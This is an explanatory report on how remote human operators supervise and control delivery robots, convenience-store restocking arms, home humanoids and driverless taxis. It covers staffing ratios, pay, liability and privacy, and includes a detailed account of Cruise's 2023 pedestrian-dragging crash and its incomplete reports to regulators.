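Several American states passed laws for delivery robots, which they call personal delivery devices, before the fleets grew large. Ohio's 2019 law requires an operator to be "actively controlling or monitoring" the robot's navigation and operation. Washington State's law of the same year requires an operator to control or monitor the robot. Texas's law, also from 2019, requires only that a human agent of the company be able to monitor the robot or take physical control of it.

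The difference matters if one person supervises many robots. An operator who is helping one robot can still take control of another a few minutes later, but is hardly monitoring it in the meantime. None of the three laws sets a staffing ratio or a maximum response time for operators. A company could probably satisfy the Texas rule with one person for a very large fleet, if that person could connect to any robot in it.

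Starship's phrase "without active human supervision" fits the Texas wording better than Ohio's. In Ohio, the company would presumably argue that someone watching a fleet map and waiting for alerts is actively monitoring every robot on it. That reading would leave "actively" with very little meaning, but it might succeed because the law doesn't say how closely the operator must watch.

San Francisco's stricter 2017 ordinance allowed only limited testing and required a human operator to stay within 30 feet of the robot. This distance rule prevented one operator from supervising robots spread across several streets, even though it set no ratio of robots to operators. It also removed the saving from hiring operators abroad.

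The state laws are clearer about who is responsible for harm. Ohio, Washington and Texas all require the company to carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance, and Texas normally treats the company as the robot's operator when assessing compliance with traffic law. An injured pedestrian can therefore claim against an insured company, but a serious injury in the United States could cost well over $100,000.

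### Low speed, low weight and blocked ramps

These light rules rest on the idea that a small, slow robot can't do much damage. Muhlenberg College's *What is Kiwibot?* lists an empty weight of about 45 pounds (20 kg) and a top speed of 2 mph. Fully loaded, such a robot hits with about 10 joules of energy, roughly as much as a one-kilogram bag of sugar dropped from a metre. A family car at 25 mph has more than 100,000 joules. The robot can also stop within a step, so it depends much less on a quick human reaction than a car does. Kiwibot's *Are robots safe for pedestrians* presents remote and on-site staff as an addition to the robot's sensors, lights and flags.

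This argument is fairly convincing for collisions at walking pace, but it gets weaker as the robots get faster. Jones reports that Coco 2 can travel at up to 13 mph in streets and bike lanes. At that speed, a robot has 42 times the kinetic energy it has at 2 mph, because energy rises with the square of speed. Coco 2 also shares the road with cars, and Jones expects distracted drivers to hit some of the robots.

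Disabled people also object that a robot can cause harm by stopping. In 2019, Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user at the University of Pittsburgh, was crossing a busy road when a Starship robot stopped on the kerb ramp she needed to get off the road. She described being stuck there as the lights were about to change. The university paused the robot trial, which later resumed.

The robot's low speed and weight did not help Ackerman. How long someone is stuck like this can depend on staffing. An operator who was already watching could move the robot in seconds, while one busy with a five-minute rescue elsewhere might not see it until the lights had changed.

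Public accounts of such incidents seldom establish what the remote operator saw or did, because the company holds the video and the logs. The incidents also seldom lead to a payment. If the person gets off the road unhurt, there is no medical bill for an insurer to settle, and the company pays almost nothing when nobody is free to move its robot. A disability-access claim could change that, and Serve Robotics lists such claims among its risks. Some residents have signed petitions to remove the robots.

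### Shelf-stackers in Japan, operators in Manila

Telexistence, a Tokyo company, makes a robot arm called the TX SCARA that restocks drinks in Japanese convenience stores. Oitzman writes in *One Cool Robot* that the arm slides along a rail behind the refrigerated shelves and moves up to 1,000 containers a day. Oitzman adds that when an item falls or ends up in the wrong place, a remote worker puts on a virtual-reality headset, takes control of the arm and fixes the problem without involving the shop's staff.

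During an intervention, the operator controls the robot directly and decides how its arm moves. Between interventions, the operator monitors the robots remotely. *VR Operator*, a 2023 job advertisement from Telexistence, lists duties including checking that all the robots are working, watching stock levels, ordering restocks and reporting faults to the repair team.

At the launch in 2022, Telexistence told the South China Morning Post that the robots could work without human help 98% of the time. In The Worldfolio's *Telexistence* (2024), the company's chief executive, Jin Tomioka, said that of more than seven million items, the robots had restocked 96% by themselves, operators in the Philippines had dealt with 2.9%, and 1.1% had failed. The later figures are probably more reliable because they come from a long period of operation. Tomioka's headline success rate of 98.9% includes the operators'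 work, so it does not measure what the robots can do alone.

### Checking the 50-to-1 ratio

In October 2025, the news site Rest of World reported from the Manila office of Astro Robotics, which employs the operators. *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore*, Outsource Accelerator's summary of that report, says each operator manages up to 50 robots, which falter about 4% of the time.

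If the 4% were a share of clock time, an average of two robots would need help at any moment for an operator supervising 50 (50 × 0.04 = 2). One person can steer only one arm at a time, so the operator would end an eight-hour shift with eight hours of work left to do.

In the same reporting, Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* gives about 50 interventions per eight-hour shift, each lasting up to five minutes. That is at most 250 minutes of work, which is 52% of the shift but only about 1% of the combined running time of 50 robots, so the 4% can't be a share of running time. It is almost certainly the share of restocks that the robot can't complete alone, as in Tomioka's breakdown.

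Fifty robots is probably the most that one person monitors, perhaps on a quiet shift, rather than the average. Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines* quotes the original report as saying that around 60 people monitor robots in over 300 stores, day and night. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so about 14 of the 60 would be on duty at once. If each store has one robot, each person on duty would monitor about 21.

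| Assumption | Work in an 8-hour shift | Robots needing a person at once, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 robots, each needing help 4% of the time | 16 hours | 2.0 |
| 21 robots, each needing help 4% of the time | 6.7 hours | 0.84 |
| 50 interventions of 5 minutes each | 4.2 hours | 0.52 |

The workload in the last row is manageable. Under the queueing assumptions used for the taxis, a robot would still wait more than five minutes on average for help if interventions arose at random and one person handled them alone. That delay hardly matters when the problem is a bottle lying behind a fridge, but the same ratio would be much harder to defend for robots that stop on kerb ramps.

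### Pay and conditions

In 2023, Telexistence offered 15,000 to 16,000 pesos a month (about $270 to $290 at the time), with health insurance, paid training and overtime pay. This fits the $250 to $315 a month reported two years later, which Outsource Accelerator compares to a call-centre wage. For a 40-hour week, $250 to $315 a month is about $1.45 to $1.80 an hour, less than Kiwibot reportedly paid in Colombia several years before.

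The advertised pay for the robot job was 13% to 21% above Metro Manila's legal minimum. That minimum rose to 610 pesos a day (about $11) in July 2023, or around 13,300 pesos a month for a five-day week. Tomioka told The Worldfolio that traditional retail workers in the Philippines might earn only $3 a day, a comparison that makes the robot job look more generous than it was.

At Japan's national average minimum wage of 1,121 yen an hour, set for late 2025, a full-time month comes to about $1,300, not the nearly $2,400 reported by Holistic News. A Manila operator therefore costs about a quarter as much as a Japanese minimum-wage worker, not an eighth. The saving per robot is much larger than this wage difference because one operator covers many shops.

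An operator who handles fifty interventions a shift puts on a headset about once every ten minutes. Rowel Atienza, a machine-learning professor at the University of the Philippines, told reporters that these repeated switches are exhausting and could cause accidents. The headsets can also cause cybersickness, a form of motion sickness, and an operator who feels ill is likely to supervise more slowly and less carefully.

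In Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023), Astro Robotics founder Juan Paolo Villonco hoped the work would lead his employees, who then numbered just over 30, to better jobs in technical support, engineering and robotics research. Jose Mari Lanuza of the Sigla Research Center, a Manila think tank, sees technology firms in "a race to the bottom" for cheap labour. Both could be right about different workers, but current pay is closer to Lanuza's description.

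The operators may also be helping to eliminate their own jobs. In 2025, Telexistence agreed to give recordings of the operators' work to Physical Intelligence, an American company that will use the recordings to train software to recover from errors by itself. A University of Michigan professor, quoted in Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* (2025), called the combination of offshoring and automation a "double whammy" for workers in rich countries. If the software learns the easy recoveries first, each remaining operator will probably supervise more robots and handle a higher proportion of difficult problems.

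It is less clear who would be liable for an operator's mistake. If an operator in Manila swung the robot's arm into a shop assistant's hand, the assistant's lawyer would have to establish how Astro Robotics is related to Telexistence before relying on vicarious liability. Manila Bulletin presents Astro Robotics as a separate start-up working with Telexistence, but Telexistence told applicants that Astro Robotics was "our local Philippines corporation". The assistant may find it easier to claim against the shop, which owes its staff a safe workplace. The shop could then try to recover the money from Telexistence, which supplies the robot, its maintenance and the remote operators for a single monthly fee.

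## Home humanoid robots operated by the maker's staff

Telexistence's shop robot only restocks one kind of fridge from behind, and its operators take over about one restock in 25. Furniture, crockery and laundry differ from house to house, so for now a person may have to do most of a home robot's work remotely. Several companies offer humanoids (robots with a head, two arms and usually two legs) that rely on remote operators in this way. The best known is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X.

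### What the makers told people

1X began taking pre-orders for its NEO humanoid robot in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month, with a refundable $200 deposit. On its order page, *NEO*, 1X promised early owners "basic autonomy" for tasks such as answering the door. For complex tasks such as laundry, an "Expert from 1X" could "remotely supervise its actions at scheduled times".

In a Wall Street Journal test quoted in Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), a person controlled the home robot NEO directly, which goes beyond supervision. A voice explained, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building," and the Journal's narrator said that this person was operating NEO with a headset and controllers. Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions* summarises the Journal's test and other demonstrations as slow and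 error-prone.

1X was open about using operators. The YouTube reviewer Marques Brownlee pointed out that 1X had labelled the two scenes in its launch video in which NEO acted alone, getting the door and putting away dishes. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, replied that everything shown as AI was fully autonomous and that he hoped to ship a "mostly fully autonomous" robot in 2026. In *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, Crowe (2025) saw "a major gap" between that promise and what NEO could do.

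Tesla was less open about its humanoid, Optimus. In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of the robot folding a shirt, and viewers spotted an operator's gloved hand at the edge of the picture. Musk said in a follow-up post that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously. That October, Optimus robots poured drinks and chatted with guests at a Tesla event near Los Angeles. Bloomberg later reported that staff were controlling much of this, which Musk had not made clear on stage. Some guests found out by asking a robot, whose operator admitted to helping. The guests lost little by being misled, but an investor could have misjudged how soon Tesla could sell robots that work without operators.

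Roaming Pigs' *The Human Inside Every Humanoid Robot* overstates its case when it says that a person controlled every humanoid demonstration of the past two years. In October 2026, Token Runner checked ten videos from robot makers. Three, all from the American company Figure, came with a statement that the robot was autonomous. One had partial labels, five had no label, and Token Runner couldn't check the last. Without a label, viewers can't tell whether a person was controlling the robot.

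### What NEO's customers get

On its product page, 1X says NEO "works autonomously by default" and that an expert can "guide" it through any chore it doesn't know. The same page repeats the more modest promise of "basic autonomy" for early owners. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, July 2026) cited a Wired interview about 1X's new video of NEO's hands doing tasks such as picking grapes and screwing in a light bulb. Engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them remotely.

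The same month, Mielnik expected NEO to reach American homes at the end of 2026, with operators controlling it at first (*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, 2026). In October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian magazine Компьютерра, described the robot as already on sale but working under an operator in a headset.

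Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), the deposit buys only a place on a waitlist, with no promised date for an invitation to buy the robot. It is unclear whether any customer had received one by early December 2026. According to 1X, the robot can do some chores on its own, and a staff member can operate it remotely to do others.

### Inside an operator session

The owner first lists the difficult chores and schedules a time for them, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. 1X says its operators need the owner's approval. Børnich has ruled out handling very heavy, hot and sharp objects.

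The operator then puts on the headset and sees through NEO's cameras. Two cameras set side by side can give a sense of depth, which helps the operator judge how far away a glass is. TechSpot reports that the rings around the robot's ears change colour to show that a person is in control.

Even when an operator controls the robot directly, software determines some of its movement. In a typical system of this kind, the operator moves a hand-held controller to move the robot's arm. The software calculates which joint angles would bring the robot's hand to the matching position, the motors turn the joints, and the operator watches the result and corrects it. NEO's arm has seven joints, one more than it needs to put the hand at any position and angle within reach, so the software also has to set the elbow's position. Each hand has another 22 degrees of freedom, too many to set with a few buttons,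 so when the operator uses controllers, the software must turn a simple squeeze into a grip.

1X says the operator sees people only as blurred figures and must respect no-go areas that the owner marks in an app. These protections help, but a robot in the hallway can still see into a forbidden bedroom if the door is open. A no-go area also protects much better if the software blocks the robot from entering than if the operator is merely told to stay out.

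Finally, the company can reuse the session as training data. The recording pairs the camera images at each moment with the movement the operator chose. Developers train a model to predict the movement from the images and a written instruction, so that it can eventually control the robot without an operator. McKay reports in *1X Announces Home Trials for NEO Gamma Humanoid Robots* that 1X had already planned to gather data this way in home trials of an earlier robot. According to AI News, 1X says that NEO owners can opt out of sharing data.

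Such recordings are valuable to robotics firms, which spend more than $100 million a year on real-world training data, according to the head of a data company in PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a "robot puppeteer" who can spend eight hours a day producing such data by pouring the same cup of coffee.

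### Humanoid cleaners by appointment

Customers can hire a humanoid robot to clean their homes instead of buying one. In October 2026, Frandino's Reuters story *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* covered a San Francisco company that offers this service. At least two start-ups in the city, Tau Robotics and Gatsby, rent out humanoid cleaners, and Tau has disclosed much more than Gatsby about how its operators work.

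Tau opened its home-cleaning service in late July 2026 at $30 per robot per hour. Its staff bring the robot to the home, and a trained operator controls it from elsewhere. In KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*, Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, said that the company had eight humanoids and was using most of them for development. Tau had cleaned more than 50 homes by September, according to Min (2026) in *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home for €26*. By December, Tau usually sent two robots per visit and had added Los Angeles to its service area.

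Tau's terms state of the robot, "A person is controlling it," which is blunter than the wording on 1X's order page. The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) lists the other main conditions. An adult must stay home for the whole visit, and anyone present can stop it. Bedrooms and bathrooms are off limits unless the customer opts in. The operator can talk to the customer through the robot's speaker but can't hear a reply, because Tau has disabled the microphones.

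*San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reports that the operator decides when to steer the robot and when to let it do a task by itself. Koch told reporters that vacuuming already worked "pretty well" and that wiping a kitchen counter was "pretty doable". Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, said he would be "very surprised" if the robots could do anything close to a useful job of cleaning a house. Outsiders can't settle this disagreement without knowing how much of each visit the robots do alone. The available reporting doesn't give that figure, as Humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid home cleaning at $30 an hour* also notes.

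Gatsby charges $150 per clean and said that its robot completed a fully autonomous one in May 2026, but one such clean doesn't show that later ones needed no help. Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* discusses what happens "when a remote operator is involved" and notes that Gatsby had not fully explained what the operator can see.

### One operator, one robot

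Tau's two robots need two operators because their fan-out is too low for one person to run both. If a person steers a robot for 45 minutes of every hour and it works alone for the other 15, its fan-out is 15/45 + 1 = 1.3. If the robot needed help only with questions such as which drawer a shirt belonged in, and a person spent ten seconds answering one after every five minutes of work, the fan-out would be 300/10 + 1 = 31.

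A remote assistant can help a taxi with a short answer because the taxi's software can already follow a path on the road. A home robot picking up a wet glass must make constant small corrections as its fingers close and the glass starts to slip. If its software could make them from a short instruction, the robot would hardly need an operator to control its movements directly.

Delay also matters, because a robot hand moving at half a metre per second travels 12.5 centimetres during a 250-millisecond delay, enough to knock the glass over. The operator in the Journal's test was in the same building as the robot, so it probably avoided most of the network delay that a customer's home might add.

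Each robot costs $50,000 to make, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. At $30 an hour, it would take 1,667 paid hours to earn that back, even if the operator and the trip to the customer's home were free. Tau is open that its recording of homes makes up the difference, writing that this "is why the service is priced the way it is".

### What the software can do alone

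In September 2026, Figure reported that its robot succeeded in 56% of attempts at household tasks across 30 homes it had never seen, compared with 9% for an otherwise identical system without pretraining on videos of people. Figure counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The success rate was 67% for making beds and 40% for tidying toys, according to *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (Hart, 2026).

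These are the company's own tests, but they show a large improvement. They also suggest that robots still fail far more often in homes than in Telexistence's shops. If an operator redid each failed task by direct control, taking as long as the robot needs for a successful one, one operator could serve at most 2.3 robots at a 44% failure rate and 25 at the shops' 4%.

In *HomeBody*, Gu and colleagues (2026) at Stanford and Caltech instead put a general-purpose AI model, GPT Astra, in charge of a Unitree G1 humanoid in an unfamiliar kitchen. The robot first explored the room, recording video and laser scans, which the model used to build a three-dimensional copy of the kitchen. The copy served as a memory of things outside the robot's current view.

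The model then carried out requests by combining ready-made skills, such as walking to a spot, picking up an object and opening a drawer. After each action it received the result and could change its plan. In one task the robot gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled milk and juice cartons. In another it fetched medicine from a closed drawer and handed it to a person. Huh and colleagues used no training data from that kitchen and taught the robot no new skills for it.

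HomeBody is good evidence that a humanoid can tidy an unfamiliar room without a person steering it. Two tasks in one kitchen are too few to show how often the robot would fail in other kitchens. It may also be slow, since the clip of it taking an object from a drawer is sped up 4 to 14 times.

The design could also greatly reduce the operator time each robot needs. A person could briefly take over the model's part of the job by pointing out the right carton on a screen, while the software did the grasping. One operator could provide this kind of remote assistance to many robots. It would bring back the risk of answers the software can't check, since a robot can hand over the wrong medicine without making any handling error.

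### Breakage, injury and privacy

If NEO drops a vase while a 1X employee is steering it, the owner can claim against 1X for the employee's negligence. If the software was in control, the owner would more likely have to prove a defect or a broken promise by 1X. One broken vase is weak evidence of a defect in a robot that 1X describes as still learning.

1X's *Pre-Order Terms* would give little help to an owner whose robot caused damage. They cap the company's liability at the deposit, even for negligence, as far as the law allows. They also exclude any warranty based on the website's product descriptions, presumably including "autonomously by default". They do not mention remote operators. However, these terms cover the pre-order, and a buyer must later accept separate Terms of Sale, which are more likely to determine who pays for damage. Gatsby has promised to replace anything its robot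 damages during a cleaning.

A cap is much weaker against a claim for injury. California law, which governs 1X's pre-order terms, generally invalidates limits on damages for personal injury from consumer goods unless the seller proves they are not unconscionable. A visiting child has not agreed to any terms. NEO could still injure someone despite its soft body. It weighs 66 pounds (30 kg) and is as tall as many adults, so a fall would release roughly 200 joules, about twenty times the energy of a loaded Kiwibot at top speed.

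Such a fall could easily have two causes, such as an operator reaching too far for a shelf and the balancing software failing to compensate. Under Tau's arrangement, an operator can also be careless in choosing to let the robot act alone. The adult who has to stay home could also get some of the blame for not stopping the visit, although The Gadgeteer notes that this person isn't there to supervise.

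Responsibility for privacy depends less on who is moving the arms, because the cameras can record in either case. Tau keeps its footage indefinitely unless the customer requests deletion, and its licence to use the footage continues after the customer closes their account. It trains its models on unblurred faces, which may include those of guests who never agreed to this. If a customer asks for deletion after training, Tau will stop using the footage but can't remove its effect on the model.

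An interviewee in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* warned that data from domestic robots could also reach outsiders through a subpoena, a search warrant or hacking. IAPP's *Privacy in the age of robotics* raises the problem that people may not know whether they are dealing with a remote operator or with software. NEO's coloured ear rings should help its owner tell which, but a guest would need to know what the colours mean.

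No court is known to have ruled on harm done by a home humanoid under its maker's remote control. Tau's service is only a few months old, so a case has barely had time to reach judgment. If one does, the logs will be important evidence. Tau records every movement command its operators send and keeps service records, including notes of anything that went wrong, for seven years. These should help show whether a person or the software moved the robot's arm, but Tau holds them. A customer who has the video deleted for privacy may also lose the best evidence of how the damage happened.

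## Cruise, 2023: frequent remote help and an incomplete crash report

Regulators also depended on a company's own records after a driverless taxi ran over and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. The taxi belonged to Cruise, which General Motors (GM) had bought in 2016. Cruise had charged for driverless rides in the city since June 2022. Within a month of the crash, it stopped all driverless operations, and its San Francisco taxi service never reopened. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024 and then absorbed what was left of Cruise into its work on driver assistance for ordinary cars.

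### How often staff helped the cars

In November 2023, when Cruise's cars were already off the road, the New York Times reported that workers had intervened to help them every 2.5 to five miles. It cited two people familiar with the operation. According to the article, quoted by DSHR's Blog (2023), Cruise had 400 cars and 1.5 operations workers per car.

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied on the forum Hacker News that the cars were getting remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023), which reproduces a CNBC story, adds the company's figure of one session every four to five miles. In it, Vogt explains that many sessions ended before a human had looked at anything. The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* reports one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

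These numbers measure different things and can all be true. The table calculates them for all 400 cars driving at once, at an assumed average speed of 12 mph.

| Published figure | What it counts | Result for 400 cars |
|---|---|---|
| One session every 4 to 5 miles | Sessions started | 960 to 1,200 an hour |
| 2% to 4% of the time | Time spent in sessions | 8 to 16 cars in a session at any moment |
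| One assistant per 15 to 20 cars | Remote assistants | 20 to 27 people |
| 1.5 workers per car | All operations staff | 600 people |

The session rate and the share of time are consistent if sessions lasted 24 to 60 seconds on average, which is plausible for a mix of quick confirmations and longer problems. If the 20 to 27 assistants were all on duty at once, they would have been busy 30% to 80% of the time, or less if many sessions ended without an assistant's help. Keeping that many assistants on duty around the clock takes roughly 85 to 115 people. Most of the 600 workers must therefore have done other jobs, presumably cleaning, charging, repairing and fetching cars.

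On these figures, the assistance centre was nearly always in sessions with several cars at once, so Gizmodo was probably right that it was helping out "pretty much all the time". The average car, however, spent at least 96% of its time outside a session.

The number of workers per car matters most for cost. DSHR's Blog calculated that 1.5 workers per car, even at an Uber driver's pay, would put a driverless taxi $162 a day behind its human-driven competitor. The figures are of little use for judging safety because they don't show how often a car would have done something dangerous without help, or how often the help was wrong. Cruise still disclosed more than the companies that refused to give the US Senate their intervention rates in 2026.

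### Ten seconds at Market Street

On 2 October, a Cruise car moved when it should have waited for remote help. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultants Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash. Cruise (2024) made both reports public in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger services. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from the two reports.

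At about 9:29 p.m., the empty taxi and a Nissan in the lane to its left set off from a green light at 5th and Market Streets. A woman was crossing on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the taxi's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the taxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

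The taxi hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped.

The taxi's response then depended on where its software located the impact. Just before contact, its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, had detected only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. After a side impact, the software was designed to pull the taxi over in the outermost lane, to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map showed the edge of the lane in the wrong place.

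The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. It might have gone on for 100 feet. It stopped early only because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software treated as a fault in the car.

Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid the woman even if its software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the taxi would have avoided her by braking 0.78 seconds before contact, since the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that point. Koopman points out that the taxi had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and that their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. Exponent is more convincing about human drivers, who typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard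 at night.

### What the remote staff saw and could do

Cruise's remote assistants were contractors in Arizona. They answered requests for help but did not monitor each car continuously, so nobody was supervising the taxi as it approached the woman.

| Time after the taxi hit her | The taxi | The remote staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.8 seconds | Runs over her and stops | Have no chance to assess the crash |
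| 1.8 seconds | Starts to pull over | Have no say in the decision |
| Within 5 seconds | Is still dragging her | Connect to live video and sound |
| 5.8 seconds | Detects a fault and begins to stop | Play no known part in the stop |
| 8.8 seconds | Comes to rest on top of her | Can see and hear the scene |
| About 8 minutes | Stays where it is | Talk through the car to rescuers, who tell them not to move it |

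The connection time in the table comes from Koopman's reading of the two reports, and Cruise's own statements about it conflict. Luu's notes on the investigation reproduce a message in which the chief operating officer told other leaders that the car had moved before remote staff connected. Two weeks later, Cruise told regulators that remote staff were connected when the car moved but gave no input until it stopped.

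Cruise interviewed members of the remote team on 10 and 12 October. According to the interviewer's notes, one had seen the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and heard bumps, and another had seen that the taxi "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel learned of these two people only after Cruise's layoffs in December. One declined to talk to the firm, and the other did not respond. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation therefore could not determine exactly what the team saw.

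To Koopman, the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. The interview notes support a weaker conclusion, because someone could see a pedestrian land on the hood and the car pull over without realising she was underneath it.

Even a remote assistant who understood the scene immediately could have done very little. Someone who connected five seconds after the impact had less than four seconds to understand the scene and act before the taxi came to rest, and the software began stopping the taxi within the first of those seconds. The remote team could have prevented the dragging only if the taxi had waited for them. Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed their permission to move again after probably hitting someone. Exponent acknowledges that an attentive human driver would have remained stopped and investigated.

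According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise nevertheless planned to answer, at a meeting with the federal safety regulator, that Remote Assistance had classed the crash as a "minor collision", for which pulling over was the designed response. Exponent's analysis attributes that judgement to the software, and no person could have made it in a twentieth of a second. Attributing the software's judgement to the remote staff is a clear, if small, example of the moral crumple zone.

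### What Cruise told the regulators

The remote team's data mattered more in the investigation than during the crash. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer used it to work out that the taxi had moved one or two car lengths with the woman underneath, and posted this in a company chat channel. More than 100 employees knew about the movement by the time Cruise had its first meeting with a regulator at 10:30. In a preparatory meeting, a company lawyer had called this second movement the "Biggest issue candidly".

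Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video that included the dragging, and to discuss the dragging if they asked. It first showed the video to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety agency. An engineer played it from his home computer, but his internet connection kept failing, and nobody from Cruise described the part that NHTSA missed.

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. About an hour later, it filed a written report that left out the dragging, although the rules required "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The paralegal who drafted it later said he hadn't known about the dragging. For the ten-day follow-up report, he asked colleagues for updates on the incident and on the woman's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that there was no news of her condition, and the paralegal filed the same account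 again. Cruise first included the dragging in its 30-day report on 3 November, after GM had pressed it to do so.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, met Cruise an hour after NHTSA did. The DMV says the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped. Almost all the Cruise employees who attended say they played the full version, though with more connection trouble, and a forensic check of the engineer's computer could not determine which account is correct. Both sides agree that Cruise did not tell the DMV about the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another government agency and received a copy of the full video on 13 October.

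Cruise briefed the CPUC by telephone, again without mentioning the dragging. The employee who made the call says he offered to show the video, but the CPUC analyst declared under oath that he did not. Cruise sent the video on 19 October in response to a formal request. It wrote in the accompanying text that the taxi had pulled out of its lane, but not that the taxi had dragged anyone.

San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials learned the most on the first day. The video played properly at their meeting, they noticed the taxi move again, and Cruise confirmed it when they asked. Journalists learned the least, because Cruise's press staff told them that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately" and kept saying so for hours after the company's leaders knew this was wrong.

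Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. The full video that Cruise gave NHTSA on the first day supports that finding fairly well. But the firm heard that an employee at the DMV meeting had later spoken of having "dodged a bullet". It did not interview any of the regulators. Smith (2024), a law scholar, notes that the firm's clients were both Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

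### Suspension, fines and a criminal charge

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, effective immediately and without a fine. It said that the taxi's behavior made the fleet a risk to the public, and that Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement had hindered the department in judging that risk. Cruise paused driverless operations in its other cities within days. On 2 November, it filed a recall of the software in 950 cars, and in December it cut 24% of its staff.

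The CPUC's penalty concerned only what Cruise had told it. In January 2024, Cruise offered to pay $75,000. A CPUC judge asked why the company should not pay $112,500, the daily maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full details. The commission imposed the higher amount on 20 June 2024. SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024) reported that the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation. Cruise's permit to carry passengers stayed suspended, according to NBC Bay Area. The settlement also required Cruise to give the CPUC and NHTSA reports on its collisions in California, according to Claims Journal (2024).

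In September 2024, Cruise settled with NHTSA through a consent order, agreeing to pay $1.5 million for the reports that left out the dragging. *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* mentions this penalty in its account of the criminal case that followed.

That case ended in November 2024 with a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold off on prosecuting as long as the company keeps to the terms. Cruise had to cooperate with government investigations, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* states that Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation".

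This admission is in tension with Quinn Emanuel's finding ten months earlier. A company may admit a charge partly to avoid a trial, so the agreement does not prove what any particular employee intended. But the admission is the company's formal position in a criminal case, and it deserves more weight than the provisional view of a law firm the company had hired.

### The injury and the account of it

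Cruise paid $2,112,500 in penalties for what it told officials. None of that money went to the woman, but SFist reports that Cruise paid her $8 million, nearly four times as much, in a separate settlement.

Because Cruise settled, no court had to divide responsibility for her injuries. The police found the Nissan's driver most at fault, which would have helped Cruise contest liability for the first impact but much less for the dragging. A negligence claim over the remote assistants' conduct would have been weak, since they had almost no time to prevent anything. A product-liability claim looks much stronger. Cruise said in its recall notice that a software update would have kept the taxi stationary, which is close to conceding that a safer design was possible.

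The penalties for Cruise's account of the crash didn't depend on any of this. Cruise would have had to give NHTSA a complete report even if the Nissan's driver had been entirely to blame for the injuries. It could have corrected the first report by adding one sentence, like the 18-word sentence it added a month later.

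## What seven companies told the US Senate about remote staff in 2026

The public learned from a newspaper's unnamed sources and a forum post by Cruise's chief executive how often the company's staff helped its cars. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked seven other companies for similar figures. One, Aurora, runs driverless trucks, and the other six (May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) develop driverless vehicles for passengers.

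### Markey's questions

Senator Markey's office sent each company 14 questions. Markey asked how often vehicles requested help, how often that help changed what a vehicle did, and how many vehicles each operator looked after. He also asked for details of every crash or near miss that a remote operator had contributed to, and for copies of the companies' internal rules.

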